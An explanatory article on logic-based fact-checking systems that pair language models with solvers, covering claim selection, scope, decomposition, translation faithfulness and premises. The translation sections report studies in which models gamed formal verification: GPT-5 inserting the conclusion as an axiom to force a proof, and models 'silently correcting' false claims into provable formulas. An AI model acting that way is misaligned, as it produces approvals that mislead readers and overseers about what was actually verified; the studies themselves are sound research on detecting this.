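# Logic-based reasoning systems against misinformation and harmful rhetoric: how they would work and where they fail

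## What a logic-based checker is and what its verdict means

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the finding with the evidence. Journalists do it by hand, and researchers have built programs that do parts of the work. A typical program picks out a claim, retrieves documents that bear on it and assigns a label such as "true" or "false". The label is often the main thing a reader receives. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that a reader cannot tell such a program's confident mistakes from its correct answers.

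A logic-based checker is meant to give readers more evidence than a bare label does. A language model, an AI system such as GPT or Claude that interprets and produces text, translates a statement into a logical formula. A solver, a program that proves formulas, refutes them, or reports that it can do neither, then tests whether the formula follows from a set of accepted facts. Researchers call this combination "neurosymbolic". It divides the work this way because language models handle ordinary prose well but make reasoning errors that are hard to spot, while solvers reason by fixed rules but can't interpret English sentences. When the solver finds a proof, a second program can replay and confirm it, which isn't possible with a label alone.

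An invented post about an invented city says, "Unemployment in our city has doubled since the mayor took office, so her policies are destroying jobs." It contains a numerical claim (unemployment has doubled), an inference (marked by "so"), and charged wording ("destroying jobs"). A logic-based checker is better suited to some of these than to others because of what logic can test.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and solvers

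An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it starts from, are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were true. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so this one is unsound.

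An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose someone argues that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lived there, so he was a pope. The premises and the conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid. By the same reasoning, all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. When a checker labels an argument as flawed, the label therefore does not mean that the conclusion is false.

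On the usual view, an argument's validity depends only on its form. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) traces the study of form to Aristotle, who replaced words with letters. "Socrates is a man. All men are mortal. Therefore Socrates is mortal" becomes "α is a β. All β are γ. Therefore α is γ." First-order logic, the formal language that many logic-based checkers use, goes further. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". The two premises become Man(socrates) and ∀x (Man(x) → Mortal(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a man then x is mortal". The conclusion becomes Mortal(socrates).

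Solvers commonly test the argument by assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. The solver adds ¬Mortal(socrates), "Socrates is not mortal", to the premises. It then substitutes Socrates for x in the general rule, which gives "if Socrates is a man then Socrates is mortal". Together with the premise that Socrates is a man, this yields Mortal(socrates), which contradicts the assumption. So the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and the argument is valid.

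Swapping two of the statements gives a different argument: Socrates is mortal, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates is a man. The solver adds "Socrates is not a man" and finds no contradiction, because Socrates might be a cat. Many solvers can return such a counterexample, which the checker can show a reader. The search can also end without an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) explains that a reasoning program stops when it finds a proof, detects that no proof exists, or runs out of resources. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can settle every question in first-order logic, so some searches will still run out of resources on faster computers.

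Logicians also call a system of reasoning sound if it never proves anything that does not follow from its premises. The Stanford encyclopedia ranks this kind of soundness above completeness, the ability to prove everything that does follow. An incomplete reasoner misses some truths, whereas an unsound one can derive falsehoods from true information. Even a sound reasoner can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. Given the two premises about toasters, it will prove that toasters are time-travel devices without making any mistake in its reasoning. People who confuse the two meanings of "sound" trust checkers for the wrong reason, because a checker that uses a sound solver has not necessarily found a sound argument, and only a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion.

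### What the solver's answer guarantees

When a solver finds a proof, it shows that one formula follows from others. The proof establishes the truth of the original sentence only if the accepted facts are true and the formula is faithful, meaning that it keeps the sentence's meaning. Somebody chose the accepted facts from sources that may be out of date or mistaken.

Two sentences from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how a translation can fail: "Tony is a ferocious tiger" and "Clinton is a lame duck". They have the same grammar, but a translator that treats them alike will turn the second into a formula containing Duck(clinton), from which a solver will correctly prove that Clinton is a duck. Kekatos and colleagues call this kind of output a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than none because it passes scrutiny that a bare prediction would fail. They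 found a study that measures the problem in legal reasoning but none for fact-checking, a serious gap for anyone who has to judge these tools.

If the accepted facts do not entail a claim, they may entail its opposite or leave the matter open. To tell these cases apart, a checker has to run the solver twice, once on the claim and once on its negation. Only a proof of the negation refutes the claim. If neither proof exists, the claim is unsupported, which is a much weaker finding. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from a database counts as unknown, not false. For example, a meeting may have happened even if the city archive holds no minutes of it. Kekatos and colleagues report that researchers routinely violate this assumption when they score claims by searching a database for supporting links and treat a missing link as evidence of falsehood.

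A checker can also take the writer's premises as given and test whether the conclusion follows from them. A verdict of "invalid" then applies only to the step from premises to conclusion, and it may result simply from a premise the writer relied on but left unstated. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" fails the test on its surface form until somebody adds the premise that bachelors are unmarried.

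### Which kinds of bad content logic can reach

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread on purpose. A checker has access to the text but not the intent, so it treats both alike.

False claims are the most straightforward target for logic. If a statement contradicts the accepted facts, the solver can prove the contradiction. Its success depends on the facts and on the translation into logic. Claims about dates, amounts and offices held are the most promising because reference sources often record them in a form already close to logic. Many solvers also handle arithmetic, which helps with words like "doubled".

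Fallacies, meaning recognised types of bad argument, are harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* separates formal fallacies, which have an identifiably invalid form, from informal ones, whose weakness is easier to explain through their content or context. A formal example from Jin and colleagues is that if Joe eats greasy food he will feel sick, and Joe feels sick, so he ate greasy food. A solver detects this error directly. An informal example from the encyclopedia is that we should reject Thompson's proposal for the wetlands because Thompson was arrested last year for hunting without a licence. A solver will find this argument invalid, but it will also find most everyday arguments invalid, including reasonable ones that make their conclusions merely likely, so the finding does not identify what is wrong. A solver will find circular arguments valid, because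 every statement follows from itself. One example is "J.K. Rowling is a wonderful writer because she writes so well", where the conclusion repeats the premise.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) uses "misleading" for content that gets its facts right but implies something false or unsupported. Suppose a fire chief announces that nobody has died in a fire since the chief took office. That may be accurate, but it misleads if nobody had died in the ten years before either, because listeners can reasonably take it to mean that the chief made the difference. A suggestion like this, beyond a statement's literal meaning, is called an implicature. A solver that receives only the literal statement will approve it, correctly by its own standard.

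Propaganda techniques are rhetorical devices that sway an audience without giving it good reasons, such as name-calling or loaded language. Loaded language often leaves the facts of a sentence unchanged ("the council's decision" against "the council's disgraceful decision"), so translation into logic tends to remove the loaded wording. Harmful rhetoric is speech that degrades, threatens or incites against people, and it may make no factual claim. For example, a solver cannot prove or refute "People like that should be run out of town." Researchers have tended to build separate tools for such speech. *The Internet Has a Dark Side* (Anderson, 2023) describes two projects at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, one on fallacies in arguments and the other on misogyny and hate speech in memes. When propaganda or abuse rests on a factual premise, a logic-based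 checker can still test that premise, though it cannot assess the contempt.

### The case for combining language models with logic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of relying on language models alone, made the case for such systems in *AI Is Terrible at Detecting Misinformation. It Doesn't Have to Be* (2022), published in the science magazine Nautilus. Elon Musk had recently taken over Twitter and dismissed many of the staff who dealt with misinformation, and Meta had just released and withdrawn Galactica, a language model that would write a convincing scientific paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Marcus thought that human moderators could not keep up and that AI would have to help, but that predicting text has little to do with verifying it. Galactica, for example, never looked up whether glass contains fibre. Marcus argued that checking such a claim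 calls for tools from classical AI, the older tradition of programs that work with explicit facts and rules. These were databases of what happened and who said what, techniques for searching the web, and programs that can infer what a text implies but does not state. Marcus conceded that none of this was ready.

The last item on that list goes beyond what a solver does. A solver can work out what a statement logically entails, but the fire chief's announcement only suggests that the chief made the city safer, without entailing it.

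Marcus did not expect technology to be enough either. In a companion essay in Communications of the ACM, written just after the release of ChatGPT, he listed the new kind of AI as one of four measures. The others were platform bans on misleading machine-written content, legal liability for producing misinformation with enough malice and in enough volume, and stricter validation of user accounts. Much of his worry was about quantity. Propagandists who only want to confuse people do not need their false stories to be consistent with one another. A checker that handles one statement at a time does not reduce that confusion unless it is also fast and cheap to run.

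Jin and colleagues had a different motive. They proposed combining fallacy detection with fact-checking because many claims are factually correct but still fallacious. One of their examples is a *Washington Times* article, which reported that deaths from extreme weather in the United States had fallen by more than 98% in a century and concluded that global warming saves lives. A fact-checker who looked only at the statistic could confirm it and miss the faulty inference that global warming caused the decline. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the typical forms of bad arguments, but did not use a solver. Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, a group that included three of the same researchers, added the translation into logic and the solver in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024).

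Language models have improved greatly since 2022. In tests by Lalwani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, working alone, told fallacies from valid arguments with 96% accuracy on textbook-style examples, but only 70% when the fallacies came from climate news. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, using Anthropic's Claude and the proof-checking program Lean.

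That proof joined a language model to a symbolic tool, much as Marcus had urged, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that the success will carry over to other fields. Lean draws on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and formal verification is hard where nothing similar exists. Fact-checkers have archives and statistical offices, but no library that defines what counts as a policy or a lost job. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still consider hybrid systems the most promising route to AI that reasons robustly, while Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls the approach a starting point and "not a panacea". The tools from the fallacy project in California work by comparing new arguments with earlier examples. Anderson quotes Filip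 Ilievski, who led the project, as saying that they can assist human moderators but "aren't sufficient on their own".

### From post to published verdict

Kekatos and colleagues divide the work of professional fact-checkers into nine stages. Fact-checkers monitor public discussion, select a claim, match it against earlier checks, construct a checkable version of it, gather evidence, reach a verdict, justify it, correct it if new evidence turns up, and intervene. In a logic-based checker, the language model helps construct the claim by writing it as a formula, the evidence becomes a set of premises, and the solver's answer is used to reach the verdict. People or other software still have to choose the posts, explain the result to readers and decide what a platform should do. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form, and every later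 stage depends on that step.

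## Turning a post into a logical formula

The invented post about unemployment reads: "Unemployment in our city has doubled since the mayor took office, so her policies are destroying jobs." Before a solver can test this post, a fact-checker or a program has to pick out a claim that evidence could settle, work out what "our city" and "the mayor" refer to, fix exactly what the claim covers, separate it from the claims around it, and write it as a formula. A language model can conveniently do all of this in one pass, but then nobody reviews how it resolved several open questions about the post's meaning.

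### Picking out a claim

A claim is checkable if someone can say what evidence would show it to be false. The first half of the post is checkable because two figures from a statistical office could refute it. "Her policies are destroying jobs" is harder to check because it is partly a causal claim. Testing it would mean estimating how many jobs the city would have had under different policies, and no table of accepted facts contains that number. A checker can still check the claim about unemployment and leave the causal one to a human.

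Many posts yield no checkable claim. No evidence could refute opinions ("the new library is ugly"), orders, wishes or most insults. Forecasts such as "unemployment will double by spring" may become checkable, but the facts that would settle them don't exist yet. Some statements are too vague to check ("this city is going downhill"), and others concern things that leave no record, such as what the mayor privately thinks of the voters. Sarcasm needs special care because the language model would translate the literal sentence, and the author means the opposite. A question asserts nothing directly but may assume something checkable. For example, "Why did the mayor hide the report?" assumes that the mayor hid a report. Some fact-checkers have a rating for posts they can't check. Kekatos and colleagues mention a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable".

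There is little evidence on how well programs make this selection on social media. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set built from language models' answers to questions, sorts statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and others. Of its 678 statements, 661 were factual claims, so a program that gave that label to everything would score 97.5%. Posts contain far more opinion and abuse than a chatbot's answers do, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a program would handle them.

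### Fixing the references and the scope

The next step is to resolve the references. "Our city" depends on who is posting, and the author's profile or earlier posts may identify the city. The formula uses m for the city and t0 for the date the mayor took office, which is in the city's records. "Has doubled" refers to a change up to the present, so the second date, t1, is roughly the date of the post.

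Some existing tools, such as the OpenFactCheck tool that Kekatos and colleagues describe, resolve a claim's references so that it can stand alone. This step does not specify the claim's scope, which they define as its quantifier ("all", "some", "ever"), time interval, population, measure, and the revision of the data used to judge it. They found no accepted way to write down the time scope of even a simple claim like "unemployment is falling".

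For the post, one reasonable choice is to let u(m, t) stand for the unemployment rate in city m at date t. The claim then becomes:

u(m, t1) ≥ 2·u(m, t0)

If the rate was 4.1% at t0 and 8.6% at t1, the solver doubles 4.1 to get 8.2, finds that 8.6 is larger, and reports that the formula holds. The arithmetic is trivial. To get to the formula, though, somebody had to settle these questions, all of which the post left open:

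- Is "unemployment" the rate or the number of people out of work? If the labour force grew from 100,000 to 130,000 while the number of unemployed rose from 4,000 to 8,000, the number doubled but the rate rose only from 4% to about 6.2%.
- Who counts as unemployed: people who claim benefits, or people who tell a survey that they are looking for work?
- Does "our city" mean the area the mayor governs or the wider region where its residents work?
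- Is t0 the month of the inauguration, the month before it, or the average for that year?
- Is t1 the date of the post or the date of the latest published figure, which may be months older?
- Should the comparison correct for the seasons, if the mayor took office in summer and the post dates from winter?
- Does the claim refer to the figures as first published or as later revised?
- Does a rise of 1.9 times count as doubling?
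- Must the rate be double now, or is it enough that it was double at some point? The second reading needs a different formula, ∃t (t0 < t ≤ t1 ∧ u(m, t) ≥ 2·u(m, t0)), which reads "there is a date t after t0 and no later than t1 at which the rate was at least twice the starting rate".

The solver can help make these choices. Kekatos and colleagues sketch this using the claim that inflation fell by more than three points between the first and third quarters. Given the published series, a solver that handles arithmetic can return a scope under which the claim is true or prove that no such scope exists. For the unemployment post, a checker could test every plausible reading. If the claim fails on all of them, the checker can refute it without guessing what the author meant. If it holds on some, the checker should name them. The list of readings has to stay short and fair, because almost any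 claim is true under some reading if there are enough definitions and dates to choose from.

This is an untested sketch, and Kekatos and colleagues list a language for stating scope among the field's open problems. They report that one group has extended first-order logic with comparisons and counting, paired 43,821 claims with formulas, and supplied a program that proves or refutes the claims against a database of linked facts. This work covers phrases such as "more than" and "at least three", but not the period, population, measure or version of the data, which make up most of the list above.

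The choice of vocabulary also matters. A language model could translate the claim as UnemploymentDoubled(m), which is a well-formed formula, but the solver could not connect it to the figures. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) gives rules for avoiding this when translating statutes. Each predicate should express one concept, anything that varies over time should take the time as an argument, and quantities should be functions that return numbers instead of being part of a predicate's name. The function u(m, t) follows all three rules.

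### Splitting compound claims

Many posts make several claims in one sentence, such as "The mayor raised taxes and closed two schools." A checker can prove such a sentence by proving each part separately, because the accepted facts prove "A and B" exactly when they prove A and also prove B. But it may not be able to refute the sentence that way. Suppose Ann and Bob ran for the same council seat, and someone posts that Ann won it and Bob won it. If the facts establish that only one person holds the seat but not who, they refute the compound claim without refuting either half. A checker that looked only at the halves would find both unsupported and miss the contradiction.

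Splitting a claim at other connectives changes its meaning. Someone who writes "if the plant closes, unemployment will double" is not claiming that the plant will close. "Unemployment doubled because of the new tax" may be false even if unemployment doubled and there is a new tax. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Experiments disagree on whether programs judge a text more accurately when they split it into small claims, check each one, and combine the results into a verdict. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) investigated why in *Decomposition Dilemmas* and found a trade-off between the accuracy gained from easier questions and the noise that splitting adds. Some of that noise comes from errors accumulating across the pieces. If a program judges each piece correctly 95% of the time and accepts a claim only when every piece passes, it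 will accept a true claim with four pieces with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, assuming the errors are independent.

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested this rule. Splitting claims, typically into two to four pieces, barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and raised the cost two- to fourfold. Results for specialised fact-checking models were mixed. By contrast, *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real claims involving numbers, reports that splitting helped, most of all for claims that were partly right and partly wrong. It attributes this to the pieces leading to better evidence.

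*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. Splitting a claim improved accuracy when each piece came with its own evidence. When every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not help on two of the test collections and could make results worse. If that is right, splitting is mainly a way of finding better evidence, and a checker that already has the relevant document gains little from it.

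*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checking models do best when claims are split to a particular fineness, which the splitting program does not always produce. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when claims were split too little, a recurring error was to accept a multi-part claim because the evidence supported one part of it. There is also no single correct split. In *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

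Language models judged the pieces in these studies. A solver, by contrast, can easily handle a long conjunction, so a logic-based checker doesn't need to split a claim to make the reasoning easier. It still has reason to split the claim, so that it can look up facts for each part and tell the reader which part failed. It can do both and still give the solver the whole formula, which avoids the problem with Ann and Bob.

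### Why a valid proof can rest on a wrong translation

As the lame-duck example showed, a solver can reason correctly from a wrong translation. It rejects a formula with a missing bracket or a number where a city should be, but it accepts a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) therefore treats validity and faithfulness as independent properties, and it catalogues the ways translations go wrong. The table applies some of its categories to invented claims.

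| Error | Original sentence | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arguments | Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office | Unemployment has at least halved since the mayor took office |
| Wrong quantifier | Some councillors took money from the developer | All councillors took money from the developer |
| Reversed conditional | If the plant closes, unemployment will double | If unemployment doubles, the plant will close |
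| Dropped condition | Every firm that took the subsidy cut jobs | Every firm cut jobs |
| Added axiom | (nothing in the post) | The mayor's policies cause unemployment |

An axiom here is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Kim and colleagues also list contradictory axioms, which are dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A checker that runs the solver on both the claim and its negation can catch some of these cases. If it finds a proof of each, the premises contradict one another, and neither proof shows whether the claim is true.

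Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model that cannot prove a conclusion from a faithful translation will distort the translation until a proof works. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 a set of 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that they could do neither. They had no library of predicates, so they made up their own, as a checker has to do with a post.

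In the simplest arrangement, the model wrote the axioms and the proof together. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the results, depending on the model and the prompt. When free to choose their answer, both models answered "uncertain" on about 43% of the problems from one collection and 27% from the other. When they answered true or false, they were right 94 to 98% of the time. Every problem in the second collection had a definite answer, so every "uncertain" there was a missed answer.

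Kim and colleagues then pressured the models by telling them which answer to prove and, in some runs, hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. The models reported failure in 40 to 76% of cases rather than force a proof. Of 124 wrong answers across the single-pass runs, 95 rested on faithful translations. The hint had some effect, though the numbers are small. About 35% of the errors made with it involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without it.

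Separating translation from proof made matters worse. The model first translated the problem, Kim and colleagues froze the translation, and the model then had to write a proof without changing it. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof worthless. In another 17, it was a piece of common knowledge that the premises had left out, which matters for arguments with unstated premises. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to find a proof without them. Across both models, the share of definite answers that were right fell to between 70% and 91%.

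DeepSeek-R1 almost never touched the frozen axioms, but it made errors earlier, in translation. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. With a faithful translation, the proof needs a linking rule that whoever wins the most medals at the place where a games is held wins the most medals at that games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place, but couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it finally reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but it used the reading anyway. Its answer happened to be correct, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kim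 and colleagues used to review translations, did not flag the mistranslation.

These two failures need different defences. A checker that sends its formulas straight to a solver avoids the failure seen with GPT-5, because a solver cannot add premises. The risk returns if the language model can revise the formulas in response to the solver's error messages, as in some systems. A program can catch changed premises by comparing those used in the final proof with a saved copy of the originals. Kim and colleagues found the 107 cases with this comparison. It cannot catch a bad translation made at the start, because the saved copy contains the same error.

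Translations also vary from run to run. Kim and colleagues ran each problem three times, and the models sometimes gave the same English premise different quantifiers. For example, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" once as a statement about some person and once as a statement about everybody. A single run will not reveal this variation, but running the checker several times and comparing the formulas is an easy way to find sentences that need human review.

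### Silent correction

Most tests of translation use true statements, but a checker mostly handles statements that may be false. A different error then becomes important, in which the system translates an invalid input into a true formula. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction.

The test uses 12,784 single steps taken from 1,179 chains of mathematical reasoning that human experts had marked as free of errors. The problems range from school word problems to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it false, for example by altering a figure or a sign. Three language models judged 97.8% of the changes effective, and a smaller check by humans gave broadly similar results. Each translation system had to formalise both versions of each step, and a proving program tried to prove or refute every formula. A faithful system should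 produce a provable formula for the original step and a refutable one for the altered version.

Three rates come out of this. With N pairs of steps, FPR is the share of the N altered steps whose formulas turned out to be provable, which measures silent correction. FNR is the share of the N original steps whose formulas turned out to be refutable. AFFR is the share of all 2N inputs for which the system produced no usable formula. Cornish and colleagues combine them as

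UFLB = ½·FNR + ½·FPR + AFFR

which is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations. It is only a lower bound because a formula can lose the meaning of a sentence and still have the right truth value, and because the proving program sometimes fails to settle a formula either way.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models fine-tuned for translation into Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four much larger general models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7). The fine-tuned models all had high rates of silent correction, higher than those of the general models. Goedel was the best of the fine-tuned models at translating correct steps, but it also silently corrected the most on the three harder sets of problems. When Cornish and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's alterations with cruder ones made by fixed rules, the share of false steps that Goedel turned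 into provable formulas rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. Goedel still had the best combined score of the four because it rarely failed in other ways, so anyone choosing among them by that score would pick the model most likely to hide errors.

Part of the gap between the two groups may come from the instructions. The prompt for the general models told them not to correct mistakes and included worked examples with false sums. Even so, they sometimes turned a false step into a provable formula. When a step gave the length of a line segment as 12 units instead of 13, GPT-5.2 produced the formula 12 = 12. When a step calculated a customer's change by adding the cost to the amount paid, Claude Opus 4.7 took the false equation as a premise and "proved" it from itself.

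The fine-tuned models gave plainer examples. Given the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118, StepFun changed 118 to 108. Given a problem in which 3 to the power x equals 5, with a false conclusion about x, Kimina made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradicted each other and the false conclusion followed. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, since developers train these systems to produce formulas that can be proved.

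Turning a false claim into a true formula is about the worst error a translator can make in fact-checking. Suppose a post says that unemployment has tripled when it has doubled, and the translator writes 2 instead of 3. The solver proves the formula from the official figures, and the checker reports that the claim is supported. The opposite error, turning a true claim into a false formula, is easier to notice because the poster will complain, whereas nobody complains about an undeserved approval. A translator can also make a bad argument look sound by adding a premise that makes its faulty inference valid.

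Cornish and colleagues tested mathematical statements, and the rates they found don't carry over to public argument. A translator could silently correct public claims less often, because fewer of them have an obvious right answer, or more often, because ordinary sentences leave more room for a charitable reading. Developers can still use the same method by taking claims that fact-checkers have rated true, changing a figure, name or comparison in each one, and seeing whether the formula changes too. Anyone buying a logic-based checker should ask for the results of such a test on the kind of claims they plan to check.

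### Definitions in mathematics and in public speech

Lean's library constrains a translation, because a model that uses the library's term for a prime number has used the right concept. The translation as a whole can still be unfaithful to the English. *Ground False*, a study of errors in formal mathematics benchmarks, examined translations that had been published as reference answers. It found that 56% of the items in one well-known collection were unfaithful to their English originals, and in six other collections the share ranged from 4.8% to 60%.

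Developers also cannot rely on a strong model to review the translations. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models pairs of mathematical statements and Lean translations, along with the surrounding definitions, and asked them to mark every mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight at finding defects, found every mismatch in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. Feng and colleagues then withheld the surrounding text, so that in 85 cases nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful. Astra recognised only 28.2% of those cases as undecidable and usually gave a definite but unsupported verdict on the rest.

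Context is usually missing on social media, as it was by design in the mathematics experiment, because posts rarely define their terms. A model that reads "unemployment" as the rate, without noting that it could mean the number of unemployed people, makes the same mistake that Astra made with the incomplete mathematics. The language model should therefore have to list the open choices as a separate output of every translation, so that a reviewer can at least see which choices it made.

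Developers can build something like a library of predicates for a narrow field. Amrollahi and colleagues did this for two parts of Texas law, using close to 200 predicates for the larger one. They drafted the vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and then pruned it. A checker for labour-market claims could similarly start from the statistical office's definitions. Nobody could complete such a vocabulary for political speech in general, where many disputes are about what the words should mean.

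### Translating back again

Amrollahi and colleagues propose a way to test translations without a reference answer. A language model translates a sentence into a formula. A separate call to the model, without access to the original sentence, translates the formula back into English, and a third call turns that English into a second formula. A solver then looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the translation passes the test.

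They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Only 45 to 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a language model compared the four texts, identified the first step that had changed the meaning, and had that step redone, for up to three rounds. This raised the share that passed to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at locating faults. It chose the first translation almost every time, largely because the prompt instructed it to look there first. When Claude located the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules. The rules that still failed tended to have exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else.

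Surviving the round trip is moderately good evidence that a translation is faithful. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their set-ups, the model judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that survived and 29% of those that did not. One of the researchers also judged 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdict, and found 13 of the 14 that survived fully faithful. But 8 of the 11 that failed were faithful too, so most of the alarms in this small sample were false, which matters on a platform where reviewers must spend time on every alarm.

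A round trip cannot detect an error that survives translation in both directions. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the back-translation will leave it out as well, and the second formula will match the first. Choices of scope go undetected in the same way. If the language model takes "unemployment" to mean the number of people claiming benefits, the back-translation will refer to that number, and the two formulas will agree. The back-translation is still useful because a fact-checker who can't read logic can read it ("the number of people claiming unemployment benefit in the city was at least twice as high in May as in the month the mayor took office") and see that the post was not this specific.

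### Reasoning over the sentence itself

Natural logic avoids translation by working directly on the words of a sentence, using rules about which substitutions preserve truth. "Some residents lost their jobs at the mill" entails "some residents lost their jobs", because dropping a detail from a "some" statement preserves its truth. The direction reverses with "no", so "no residents lost their jobs" entails "no residents lost their jobs at the mill", but not the other way around.

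ProoFVer, a fact-checking system from the early 2020s, applied this to claims and evidence. It rewrote one into the other piece by piece and labelled each change with the logical relation between the old words and the new. Replacing "Lyon" with "France" in "the mayor was born in Lyon" makes the statement more general, so the evidence supports the claim. Replacing it with "Spain" gives a statement that excludes the original, so the evidence refutes the claim. Fixed rules determined the verdict from the labels alone, so the explanation shown to readers was the actual basis of the verdict. This is seldom true of the explanations language models write for their own answers. Kekatos and colleagues report that ProoFVer beat the next best system by 13.2 percentage points on items that researchers had altered to change the correct answer.

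A neural network still chose the labels and could choose wrongly, but a reader who knows that Lyon is in France can spot a bad label without learning the notation a formula requires. Natural logic covers a narrower range of claims, however. It handles substitutions within a sentence well, but it cannot take two monthly figures from a table and multiply one of them by two, so the claim that unemployment has doubled still needs the formula.

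## Finding the premises and reading the solver's answer

A formula such as u(m, t1) ≥ 2·u(m, t0) represents the claim that unemployment has doubled, but a solver can't test it without premises. Professional fact-checkers rarely observe the facts themselves. Kekatos and colleagues cite Graves, who studied American fact-checking organisations and found that checkers establish truth by fitting a claim to a web of accepted sources. A logic-based checker does the same with formulas, so its verdicts depend on which sources somebody accepted.

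### Where premises come from

Knowledge graphs are the easiest source to use. They store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lyon, located in, France", which a program can rewrite as LocatedIn(lyon, france) without a language model. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) groups these databases by how they are built. Experts curate some, volunteers edit others, such as Wikidata, and programs fill the rest by extracting facts from web pages. A wrong entry may be a person's mistake or a program's misreading, so a checker should record where each premise came from.

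A statistical office takes responsibility for its figures and publishes a definition of what it measured. The checker should store that definition with the number, along with the publication date, because offices revise their figures. Documents found by a search engine cover far more subjects, but a language model has to translate their sentences into logic, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes with premises as with claims.

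Earlier fact-checks contain evidence that a journalist has already found and weighed. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, collected 13,106 articles from the American site PolitiFact and picked out the sentences that link to a source, to use as premises. Many of these sentences make little sense on their own, so a language model rewrote them. "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". The rewriting improved search by up to 30% on a standard measure of how high the right evidence ranks. Giving language models the premises also improved their verdicts, but the premises came from an article about the same claim, which makes the task easier than judging a new claim.

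Sahitaj and colleagues tested the rewrites by checking whether each new sentence entails the old one. This test catches lost facts but not invented details. If the old sentence says "took office in 2019", a rewrite that says "took office in March 2019" would pass even if the month is wrong, because it still entails the old sentence.

Facts alone seldom settle a claim, so the checker also needs rules, such as that a person is born in only one city. Kekatos and colleagues describe RuDiK, a program that mines rules from a knowledge graph, including the negative rules that make refutations possible. A mined rule summarises the data and may have exceptions, so a person should approve it before a solver treats it as always true.

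### Proved, refuted or undetermined

The checker runs the solver on the claim and on its negation, which gives four possible results.

| Proof of the claim? | Proof of its negation? | What the checker can report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Proved: the claim follows from the premises |
| No | Yes | Refuted: the premises rule the claim out |
| No | No | Undetermined: the premises leave the claim open, or the solver ran out of time |
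| Yes | Yes | No verdict: the premises contradict one another |

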